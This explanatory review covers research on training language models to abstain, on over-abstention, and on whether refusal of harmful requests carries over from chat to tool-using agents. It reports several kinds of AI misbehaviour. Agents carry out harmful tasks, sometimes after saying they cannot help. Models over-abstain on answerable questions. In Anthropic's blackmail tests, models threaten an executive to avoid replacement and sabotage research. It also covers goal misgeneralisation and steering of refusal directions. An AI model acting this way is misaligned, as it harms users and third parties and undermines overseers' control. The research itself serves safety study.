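*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger penalty may not have the intended effect. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model produces a group of replies to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the reply's "advantage", and training makes replies with a high advantage more likely.

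If seven of eight replies in a group abstain and one is wrong, the wrong reply's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 4, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. One right reply among seven abstentions would get +√7. Once a model answers rarely, errors and right answers therefore have advantages of equal size whatever the penalty, and the threshold for answering returns to 50%.

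### How training collapses

Training with three rewards can also produce a model that declines every question. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 90% chance of being right on a third of the training questions and a 20% chance on the rest. The average reward for answering is 0.8 on the easy questions and −0.6 on the hard ones. The best policy is to answer only the easy ones, which averages about 0.27 per question. Answering everything averages about −0.13, which is worse than the 0 for declining everything.

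A model that can't yet tell the two groups apart can raise its average reward towards zero by answering all questions less often, so training appears to be going well. But reinforcement learning trains the model only on its own outputs. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, it produces hardly any correct answers to easy questions, so it doesn't get the rewards that would teach it to start answering them again.

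Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that in their setting it doesn't prevent this. If s is the probability of answering, the push from the reward and the pull from the added term both contain the factor s(1 − s), so both shrink as s approaches zero.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 500 questions that it answered correctly 94–97% of the time when required to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions in the mix, and the probability stayed at 1.000, so that signal had caused the model to abstain on the easy questions. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed in the same way but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

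The result has limits because Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, and their model chose between answering and declining with its first token, which makes the choice sharper than in ordinary text. But collapse also appears without this setup. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the three standard rewards, and with small batches the model soon abstained on every question. They attribute this to groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, which are common early in training and always favour abstaining.

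In the opposite collapse, the model stops abstaining altogether. This happens when abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, and afterwards there are no abstentions to reinforce. Gao and colleagues trained a model this way and then switched to a reward that favoured abstaining on questions it couldn't answer, but the model still never abstained.

Training can teach a model to abstain mostly on hard questions if the penalty for wrong answers is neither too low nor too high. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers. The model always answered with no penalty and always abstained with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell to about 10%, while its rate on the hard puzzles stayed above 95%.

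### Three repairs from 2026

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model can answer the question. It treats a question as answerable if any reply in the group is right, and abstaining then receives the same penalty as an error. If no reply is right, abstaining earns +1. To avoid early collapse, half of the data in a first stage of training uses a plain right-or-wrong reward. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

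| Training | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt allowing abstention | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three fixed rewards | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Compared with prompting, KARL cut errors by more than two-thirds and slightly raised the number of right answers. Its trade-off, which Gao and colleagues describe as superior to that of the other methods, is better only for a range of penalties. Compared with the three fixed rewards, KARL gives 7.8 points more right answers but also 5.2 points more errors, so it is better only if the penalty for an error is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right answer. KARL's own reward makes the extra errors likely, because a single lucky reply is enough to mark a question as one the model should answer.

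TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, keeps the three rewards but adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. This raises the advantage of abstaining when most attempts fail and lowers it when most succeed. Pan and colleagues criticise the standard rewards for fixing the threshold at 50%, but their correction also changes sign at 50%, so it strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving it.

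The evidence for TIAR is weak. It beat the standard rewards on 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, about what chance would give, and each result comes from a single training run. In the paper's results for Llama, TIAR is clearly best in one scenario and tied for best in another, although the paper claims the best scores in five of six.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether models need to learn to abstain. Their method, TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly and handles abstention through selective prediction, using a separate confidence estimator.

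Zhang and colleagues compared methods at equal coverage by setting the threshold so that TAPS answered as many questions as each abstention-trained model. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, TAPS with a probe estimator had a selective risk 1.5 points lower than the standard three-reward method and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than two other methods. The 1.5-point advantage over the three-reward method came from one reasoning model, and TAPS did slightly worse than that method on the other two models.

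About 84% of the answers that the three-reward models withheld would have been wrong. Applying semantic entropy to the untrained models gave almost the same figure. The trained models made fewer errors mainly because training had improved their answers, rather than their choices about when to abstain.

TAPS is also easier to control, because a developer can change the share of questions answered by adjusting a number after training. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 should raise the confidence a model needs before answering from 25% to 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained models with these rewards, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases. Other details of training seem to matter more than the reward. With the standard rewards, Llama 3.1 8B answered 46% of Natural Questions in the experiment by Gao and colleagues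 and 77% in the one by Zhang and colleagues.

Che and colleagues similarly recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the threshold only once the model is in use. Both approaches need a good estimator, but most users of commercial models can't train a probe like the one in TAPS.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Counting only errors makes any cautious model look good. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the training penalty from 0 to 10 in tests on competition maths problems, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%. But right answers also fell, from 88.6% to about 63%, as abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%. The cautious model lost roughly three right answers for each error it avoided, so it is better only if an error does about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That is plausible for a drug dose, but less so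 for homework, where a student can check the result.

An abstention is also less of a problem if another model or a person can take over the question. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each puzzle that a cautious model declined to a bolder one, and reached 88.1% accuracy with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle. In a hospital, the fallback may be a doctor with little time. If the doctor learns that half of the model's abstentions are unnecessary, they may give the necessary ones less attention.

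High recall can hide over-abstention. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on every unanswerable question in the dataset for unclear intent, but only 78.5% of its abstentions were warranted. Judging by the apparent sample sizes, it declined 14 of the 49 questions it should have answered. Pan and colleagues report that all of Gemini 3's abstentions on subjective questions were warranted, so its 50% accuracy there must have a cause other than the severe over-abstention they cite.

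### Question types absent from training

Abstention training can transfer poorly to a new question format. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions and tested it on multiple-choice school science. R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model by imitation to answer "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, made the model decline 88% of the science questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 82% to 10%. With KARL, the model answered 80% correctly and declined 9%. On biomedical questions, KARL cut errors from 44% to under 10% and slightly raised the number of correct answers.

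Training on factual questions can also make a model abstain too often on reasoning problems. On a varied set of reasoning puzzles, training with three fixed rewards raised Llama's abstentions from 2% to 28% and lowered its correct answers from 64% to 53%. KARL lowered correct answers by only two percentage points. Neither method had much effect on school arithmetic.

These tests change the subject or format, but all their questions have answers. A harder test is whether a model that learns to admit ignorance of facts will also notice a missing number or a false premise. Pan and colleagues come closest to this test, because they trained Llama to abstain using 656 factual questions that all have answers, then tested it on AbstentionBench. They compared five training methods, and all five produced recall between 45% and 47% on the false-premise dataset. The choice of method made almost no difference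 there, but without a score for the untrained model, we can't tell whether training helped.

The checkpoints that Kirichenko and colleagues tested also suggest that abstention is more than one skill, since the same stage of post-training improved it in most scenarios but worsened it when questions lacked context. A developer who wants a model to ask for missing details, such as the dog's weight, probably needs to train it on questions with details left out.

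## From chat to agents: whether safe behaviour carries over

Abstention training often fails to carry over from one type of question to another. Going from answering questions to taking actions is a much bigger change, and it could also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

An agent is a language model connected to tools and able to take a series of actions, each affecting what it sees next. Suppose someone asks an agent to move a dentist appointment. A surrounding program sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model writes a call to the calendar tool, the program runs the call and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes its next call. This continues until the model gives a final answer. The model may have exactly the same parameters as a chatbot, but three things change:

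- Inputs: the prompt now holds tool descriptions, web pages or files, and a growing record of earlier steps. The user's request may be a small part of it.
- Outputs: a person can ignore a chatbot's text. An agent's text can be a command that a program runs at once, such as deleting a file.
- Situations: an agent that books the wrong flight next sees a page confirming the wrong flight. It would never have met that page if it had booked the right one.

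In the last case the model's own actions produce the shift, and nothing in the outside world has to change.

### Small errors and unfamiliar situations

Imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, had this problem long before language models. Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, with thousands of frames from the middle of the lane and almost none from the verge. A small steering error takes the car towards the verge, where it has few examples to copy, so it is more likely to err again. The reference distribution is the set of situations the expert encounters, and the car's own steering errors take it outside that distribution.

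Let H be the number of steps in a task, and let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step while the system is still in situations the expert would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case the system never recovers, so it also gets all the remaining steps wrong. Adding this up gives

expected errors ≤ Σₜ ε(H − t + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task length. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 errors in a task of 100 steps and 20 in a task of 200. A system that always recovered at once would average 0.1 and 0.2.

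*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) credits a bound of this form to Ross and Bagnell, and says the square arises because the learner cannot get back on track. One remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The expert labels the situations the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those too. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

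*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in some environments no algorithm can keep its error from growing with H², where H is the number of steps in the task, even if it can query the expert. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that if a learner knows how the environment responds to each action, its error need only grow with H^(3/2), and that no method can do better in general.

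How far this applies to a language model depends on its training. Pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies are both forms of imitation, so a model trained only in these ways rarely has to continue from its own mistakes during training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, including the bad ones, which gives it practice at recovering from mistakes.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

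In a simpler calculation, errors are independent and any error ruins the task. An agent with a 1% chance of error per step then has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the length of task it completes with probability s is

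H_s = ln s / ln p.

With per-step accuracy p = 0.99, a task can be 69 steps long and still have an even chance of success. With p = 0.999, it can be 693 steps long. Raising accuracy by less than one percentage point per step therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer.

Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and added its number to a running total. When answering without reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15, fewer than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors.

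Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as right if the model correctly updated a total that was already wrong. The growing length of the prompt or the errors in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. With a correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of errors rose, their accuracy at that turn fell, and greater size did not prevent it.

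This "self-conditioning" may occur because text that contains mistakes tends to contain more of them, so the language model is continuing a familiar pattern. The car's errors near the verge have a different cause, which is that the verge is unfamiliar. If this explanation of self-conditioning is right, it is the same tendency to favour likely text that McCoy and colleagues found in their ciphers.

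Reasoning models were largely unaffected. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers had all been wrong or all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to complete the task more than to produce likely text. They also didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped ordinary models too, but prompting them to check their work helped only partly.

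Adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, though Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks. Self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for current agents, which reason before they act, than it was for the models of 2025. But reasoning well at the next step can't undo an earlier action, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

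### Refused in chat, carried out in a browser

An agent can also do harm by competently carrying out a request it should have refused. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat still refuse them when they operate a web browser. They wrote 100 harmful requests, each with a chat version and a browser version. For example, if the chat version asked for a harmful plan, the browser version asked the agent to email the plan. Most of the tests used mock websites.

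When asked directly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent. The other agents varied widely:

| Model behind the browser agent | Harmful requests attempted |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |
| o1-mini | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% |
| o1-preview | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% |

An agent that can't use a browser would also look safe, so Kumar and colleagues first checked that each agent could complete ten harmless tasks. The tendency to refuse harmful requests fell least in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, so giving a model a browser doesn't inevitably cause a large drop.

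Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that agent prompts are out of distribution for refusal training. This training mostly uses short conversations, and its designers can't foresee every harmful thing an agent might do. The reference distribution here is the refusal training data, which fits the stage-relative definition of Wang and colleagues, because a prompt can be ordinary for pretraining and unusual for refusal training. But outsiders can't inspect the refusal data of a model like GPT-4o.

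One experiment tested the effect of prompt length by putting about 25,000 tokens of HTML from a Wikipedia page before each chat request. Compliance rose only for Gemini. Kumar and colleagues report a similar result for models that had access to tools but were otherwise used in chat. Neither length nor tool access alone seems enough to explain why models comply more as agents, which leaves the content and layout of agent prompts as possible causes.

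Part of the gap may come from the requests themselves, since the browser versions were close to the chat versions but added details such as a recipient. Kumar and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it made some errors in both directions.

Some of the agents wrote that they could not help, then went on with the task anyway.

### Matched requests with and without tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured this failure with more closely matched requests in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote harmful and harmless requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each model the same underlying request with and without tools. The tools could, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked each tool call for forbidden features, such as a request for protected data or an empty approval field.

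Their main measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = (refused in chat, but unsafe call with tools) / (refused in chat)

A model that rarely refuses therefore can't raise or lower its score that way. The table shows the results under ordinary prompting. The overall figure combines three system prompts, one of which encourages tool use. The last two columns show the other two separately.

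| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence overall | With a neutral system prompt | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. A model's refusal rate in chat is evidently a poor predictor of what it will do with tools. False alarms explain little of the divergence, because the program flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

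Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model seems to have been less likely to use tools in general. It called them on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Probably few of the chat refusals were statements of inability, even though a model without tools can't change a grade. Without tools, the models declined at most about 1% of harmless requests.

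A more serious weakness in the matching is that only the prompts for the tool setting named particular tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of the wording. They also scored a single tool call without running it, which is a very small part of what an agent does. All five models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025, so they are weak by the standards of late 2026.

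*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that open models given plain harmful requests first issued a search call and then declined in words. A user who saw only the final reply would not know about the search call.

### The format of tool descriptions

If tools and wording both matter, it helps to change one part of the prompt at a time. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tool Specifications Matter*, keeping the user's request fixed. They found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

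To find the cause, they computed the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. A new request's refusal score is how far its activations lie along this direction. They used AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well the refusal score separated 120 harmful requests from harmless rewrites of them. They then added the parts of an agent prompt one after another.

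| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| With agent role and instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| With tool descriptions added, in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| JSON descriptions with the words replaced by nonsense | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

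Agent developers normally use JSON, a machine-readable notation of nested brackets and labels, to tell a model which tools exist and what each one needs. Tool descriptions in JSON caused the largest drop in every model, and putting the same information into plain text reversed most of it. Keeping the brackets but removing the meaning reversed little or none of the drop, so the format of the descriptions did more harm than their content.

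Sclar and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to prompt formatting, where a couple of colons changed a model's score, but here the layout weakens a signal for refusing harmful requests.

The evidence that the signal affects behaviour is weaker. When Pan and colleagues subtracted the average change that JSON makes to Llama's activations, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%. This garbled a few outputs, and doubling the subtraction garbled most. In the five models Gupta and colleagues tested, a weaker refusal signal predicted unsafe calls (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86), but restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of those calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the prevented cases the model made no call, and the calls it still made were mostly unsafe, so the signal seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether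 the call is safe.

Pan and colleagues also used their finding to build a safeguard. The model reads the tool descriptions in plain text and judges whether the request is safe before the agent starts work with the usual JSON descriptions. Across four models, this raised average refusal of harmful agent tasks from 23.8% to 70.6%. The same check with JSON descriptions reached 45.0%, so much of the gain came from the format. GPT-5.4-mini was an exception, refusing more harmful tasks when the check used JSON (66% against 57%), but it handled fewer tasks correctly overall with JSON because it did worse on the harmless ones.

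### Stronger models

There is less evidence on the leading models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026) tested six of the strongest models then available, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden tool call. The failure therefore extends beyond small open models, but most of the test scenarios were adversarial, so the rates are a poor guide to behaviour on direct requests. As with Command R, much of the difference between the models came from how often they used tools at all.

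Pan and colleagues report the most recent public figures for direct requests among these studies. Without a safeguard, Gemini 3.1 Flash refused 40% of 176 harmful agent tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini refused 39%. Both are smaller members of their model families, and the study doesn't report how often they refused the same tasks in chat.

Developers have since reported progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that, on its coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also declines harmless ones more often. Both results compare an agent with an earlier one, so they don't show whether safety still differs between chat and agentic use. Anthropic evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 separately on harmful chat requests and on malicious use of agents, which is sensible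 if results on one don't reliably predict results on the other.

### The argument that refusal is the wrong tool

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) rejects the idea that safe behaviour has failed to transfer from chat to agents, arguing that it is a category error to expect it to transfer.

In chat, they argue, the harm is in the text. A defamatory paragraph is defamatory whoever asked for it, so a model can learn from labelled examples which texts to withhold. Actions are different. Deleting a folder is right if its owner asked for that and wrong if the owner only wanted a list of the files, though the command is the same in both cases. Let auth(a) be the authority that action a exercises, and A the authority the user granted. The action goes too far when

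auth(a) ⊄ A.

Li and Zhao hold that A is missing from the text the model reads. If they are right, training on text can teach a model only surface cues that happen to accompany harm, and training on more agent prompts would not solve the problem.

One framework divides good conduct into competence (doing what the user intended), restraint (staying within the granted authority) and resistance (not obeying a malicious request or an instruction planted by an outsider). The usual tests score whether a model refuses harmful requests and complies with harmless ones. Suppose two agents find the right document, one by opening a single folder and the other by opening the whole account. Both get the same score, although only the first showed restraint.

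The proposed remedy is least privilege, an old principle of computer security that gives a program only the permissions its task needs. A separate program checks every call against those permissions, then allows it, narrows it or refers it to a person.

Li and Zhao cite a study in which models used no more authority than they needed in fewer than 15% of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in agentic coding more often than GPT-5.5 did, for example by taking actions the user had not requested, though absolute rates stayed low.

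The matched-request results are much harder to reconcile with their account. If a model refused a request in chat, the text was enough for it to recognise the harm, and that text was still there when tools were added. Rewriting tool descriptions from JSON into plain text does not change any authority, so if missing information about authority were the cause, the rewriting should not have changed the refusal signal. Safety reminders should also have had little effect, but they reduced unsafe calls in all five of Gupta and colleagues' models.

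Some of the unsafe calls in that study exceeded the model's authority, such as a trade without an approval ticket, but the call itself showed that the ticket was missing. A developer can often state an agent's permissions in the prompt, for example that it may read a calendar but not delete entries from it. A model may ignore the statement, which is a good reason for a separate check. But because the text can contain the relevant information, the claim that training can't teach restraint is too strong.

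Least privilege also doesn't cover the requests in these experiments very well. If a fraudster tells an agent to send a false invoice from the fraudster's own email account, a permission check would allow it, because the fraudster is the user and has authorised the agent to send email. Li and Zhao count obedience to a malicious request as a failure of resistance, but an agent can only detect such a request by judging its content, which refusal training is meant to teach.

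The category-error argument therefore applies best when an agent responds to a harmless request by doing more than anyone asked. For plainly harmful requests, distribution shift is the better description, as long as one specifies which training stage the prompt falls outside. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use repeatedly pairs JSON descriptions with taking action. If that is right, an agent prompt is unusual relative to refusal training but ordinary relative to tool training, and the model does what tool training taught it. The experiments are consistent with this explanation, but Pan and colleagues did not examine the training data.

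### Agents that may quit

Many requests to agents are harmless but unclear, and a good agent should stop and ask. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) treats quitting as an action the agent can choose at any step. In one example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access to a smart lock for a delivery, but the agent can't be sure which person the user means. Guessing could let a stranger into the house, while quitting to ask causes a short delay.

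Quitting an unsafe task is abstention applied to actions. A standard agent prompt describes how to use tools and how to finish, but gives the agent no explicit way to quit if the task is unsafe. Bonagiri and colleagues compared that prompt with one that only gave the agent the option to quit, and one that required it to quit if it lacked information or could not rule out negative consequences.

They tested 12 models on 144 scenarios in which a language model simulated tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. The explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows some of the results for the explicit instruction.

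| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 and 2.22 | 1.05 and 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 and 1.87 | 1.16 and 0.85 | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.88 and 1.30 | 1.05 and 0.92 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 and 2.11 | 1.96 and 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 and 0.41 | 0.78 and 0.81 | 0% |

Helpfulness fell on average, but the effect differed between models. Averages calculated from the published scores show a drop of about 0.10 for the six commercial models and a gain of about 0.04 for the open ones. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell by more than a quarter. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, so the instruction could hardly have made it safer.

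Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks, yet its helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute this to agents mostly quitting tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible here, because Claude's helpfulness was low to begin with and every scenario was deliberately risky and underspecified. Most of an agent's ordinary work is neither, and an instruction to quit whenever negative consequences are possible could, if taken literally, stop an agent from sending almost any email. The study has no set of routine tasks, so the 0.03 drop shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much the instruction would reduce helpfulness in everyday use.

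GPT-5 may be the more encouraging case. It started with the highest scores on both measures, quit far less often than Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and still became safer.

Giving agents an explicit way to decline may also matter for harmful requests. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when they worked as agents without a refusal mechanism. When the researchers made refusal an explicit action and added a step for reasoning about safety, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that some agents that comply with harmful requests could recognise the harm and refuse if the set-up prompted them to look for it and let them decline.

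An agent's safety depends on when it stops as well as whether it stops. A chatbot that says "I don't know" changes nothing, but an agent that quits halfway through moving a company's files may leave some in the old place and some in the new, which can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Before quitting, an agent therefore has to weigh the harm of its next action against the harm of leaving the job unfinished. The best time to ask about an unclear instruction is usually before the first action that can't be undone.

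## Why safety training fails to reach agents: missing coverage or wrong aims

A system can fail under distribution shift by losing the ability to do what its designers intended, or by competently doing something else. A model that names last year's governor when asked for the current one lacks up-to-date information. By contrast, in goal misgeneralisation the system behaved as intended in training, keeps its abilities in the new situation, and uses them for an unintended goal. An agent that refuses a request in chat and carries it out in a browser has kept its abilities. This doesn't show that it has a wrong goal, because its safety training may not have covered browsers.

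### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

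The reward was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another test, the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the average probability of that path over agents that each pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ) the average over fixed programs that pursue none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and

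p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid maze, this comparison put the probability of pursuing a goal at 99.99% for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and at 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation needs a prior over all possible goals and soon becomes intractable, so nobody can settle the question this way for a language model.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal may be more dangerous than one that has lost its abilities, because it can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

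A little variety in training fixed much of the problem. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that learned to pursue the coin by training further on the new levels, without any reward information from them.

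### Why uncertainty need not reveal a wrong goal

Abstention depends on some signal that an answer or action may be wrong, and an agent with a wrong goal may not produce one. Its uncertainty is usually about which action to take or how much reward will follow, and the CoinRun agent could have low uncertainty about both. It had run right in many thousands of training levels. Its estimate of future reward was highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change it.

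Training several copies of a model and checking whether they disagree is a common way to expose hidden uncertainty. It probably wouldn't have worked here either, since Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random seeds.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Asking consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. They found that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so the agents couldn't be unsure about it.

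Language models are in a different position, because they can describe in detail the rule they are about to break.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Its instructions included a harmless goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with the company's new direction. The emails also implied that honest objections would fail.

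Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with this prompt. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then sent the threat. Instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage lowered Opus 4's rate only to 37%. In a control version with no planned replacement and no conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

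Anthropic had refined the scenario until its own models misbehaved and had deliberately closed off the good options. It also acknowledged that placing the affair so close to the shutdown may have suggested that the model was meant to use it. The rates therefore show what models could do under pressure, but they don't indicate how often a deployed agent would do it.

### Anthropic's explanation

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: post-training accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities had a bad side effect, or safety training left a gap. They think the gap was the main cause. The vast majority of Anthropic's safety training data for the Claude 4 models was ordinary chat without tools. In an agent setting, they suggest, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what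 it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction.

Distribution shift is defined here relative to a stage of training. A scenario in which an AI is threatened and has access to secrets is unusual relative to chat-based safety training but familiar from pretraining.

One test supports the idea directly. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't affect the ethics of the situation, but it could weaken the connection to the character that safety training had shaped. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour.

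Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Amount | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
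| Scenarios like the tests, with responses that discuss ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The researchers generated the responses that discussed ethics using added instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then deleted those instructions before training. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. For example, a user in charge of a power grid's cybersecurity asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval.

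### What kind of coverage matters

These numbers fit the coverage explanation less well than they first appear to. If the model had only lacked examples of agents facing temptation, 30 million tokens of such examples should have helped a lot, but they removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. A tenth as much data, from a setting where the model had no tools and faced no temptation itself, removed nearly all of it.

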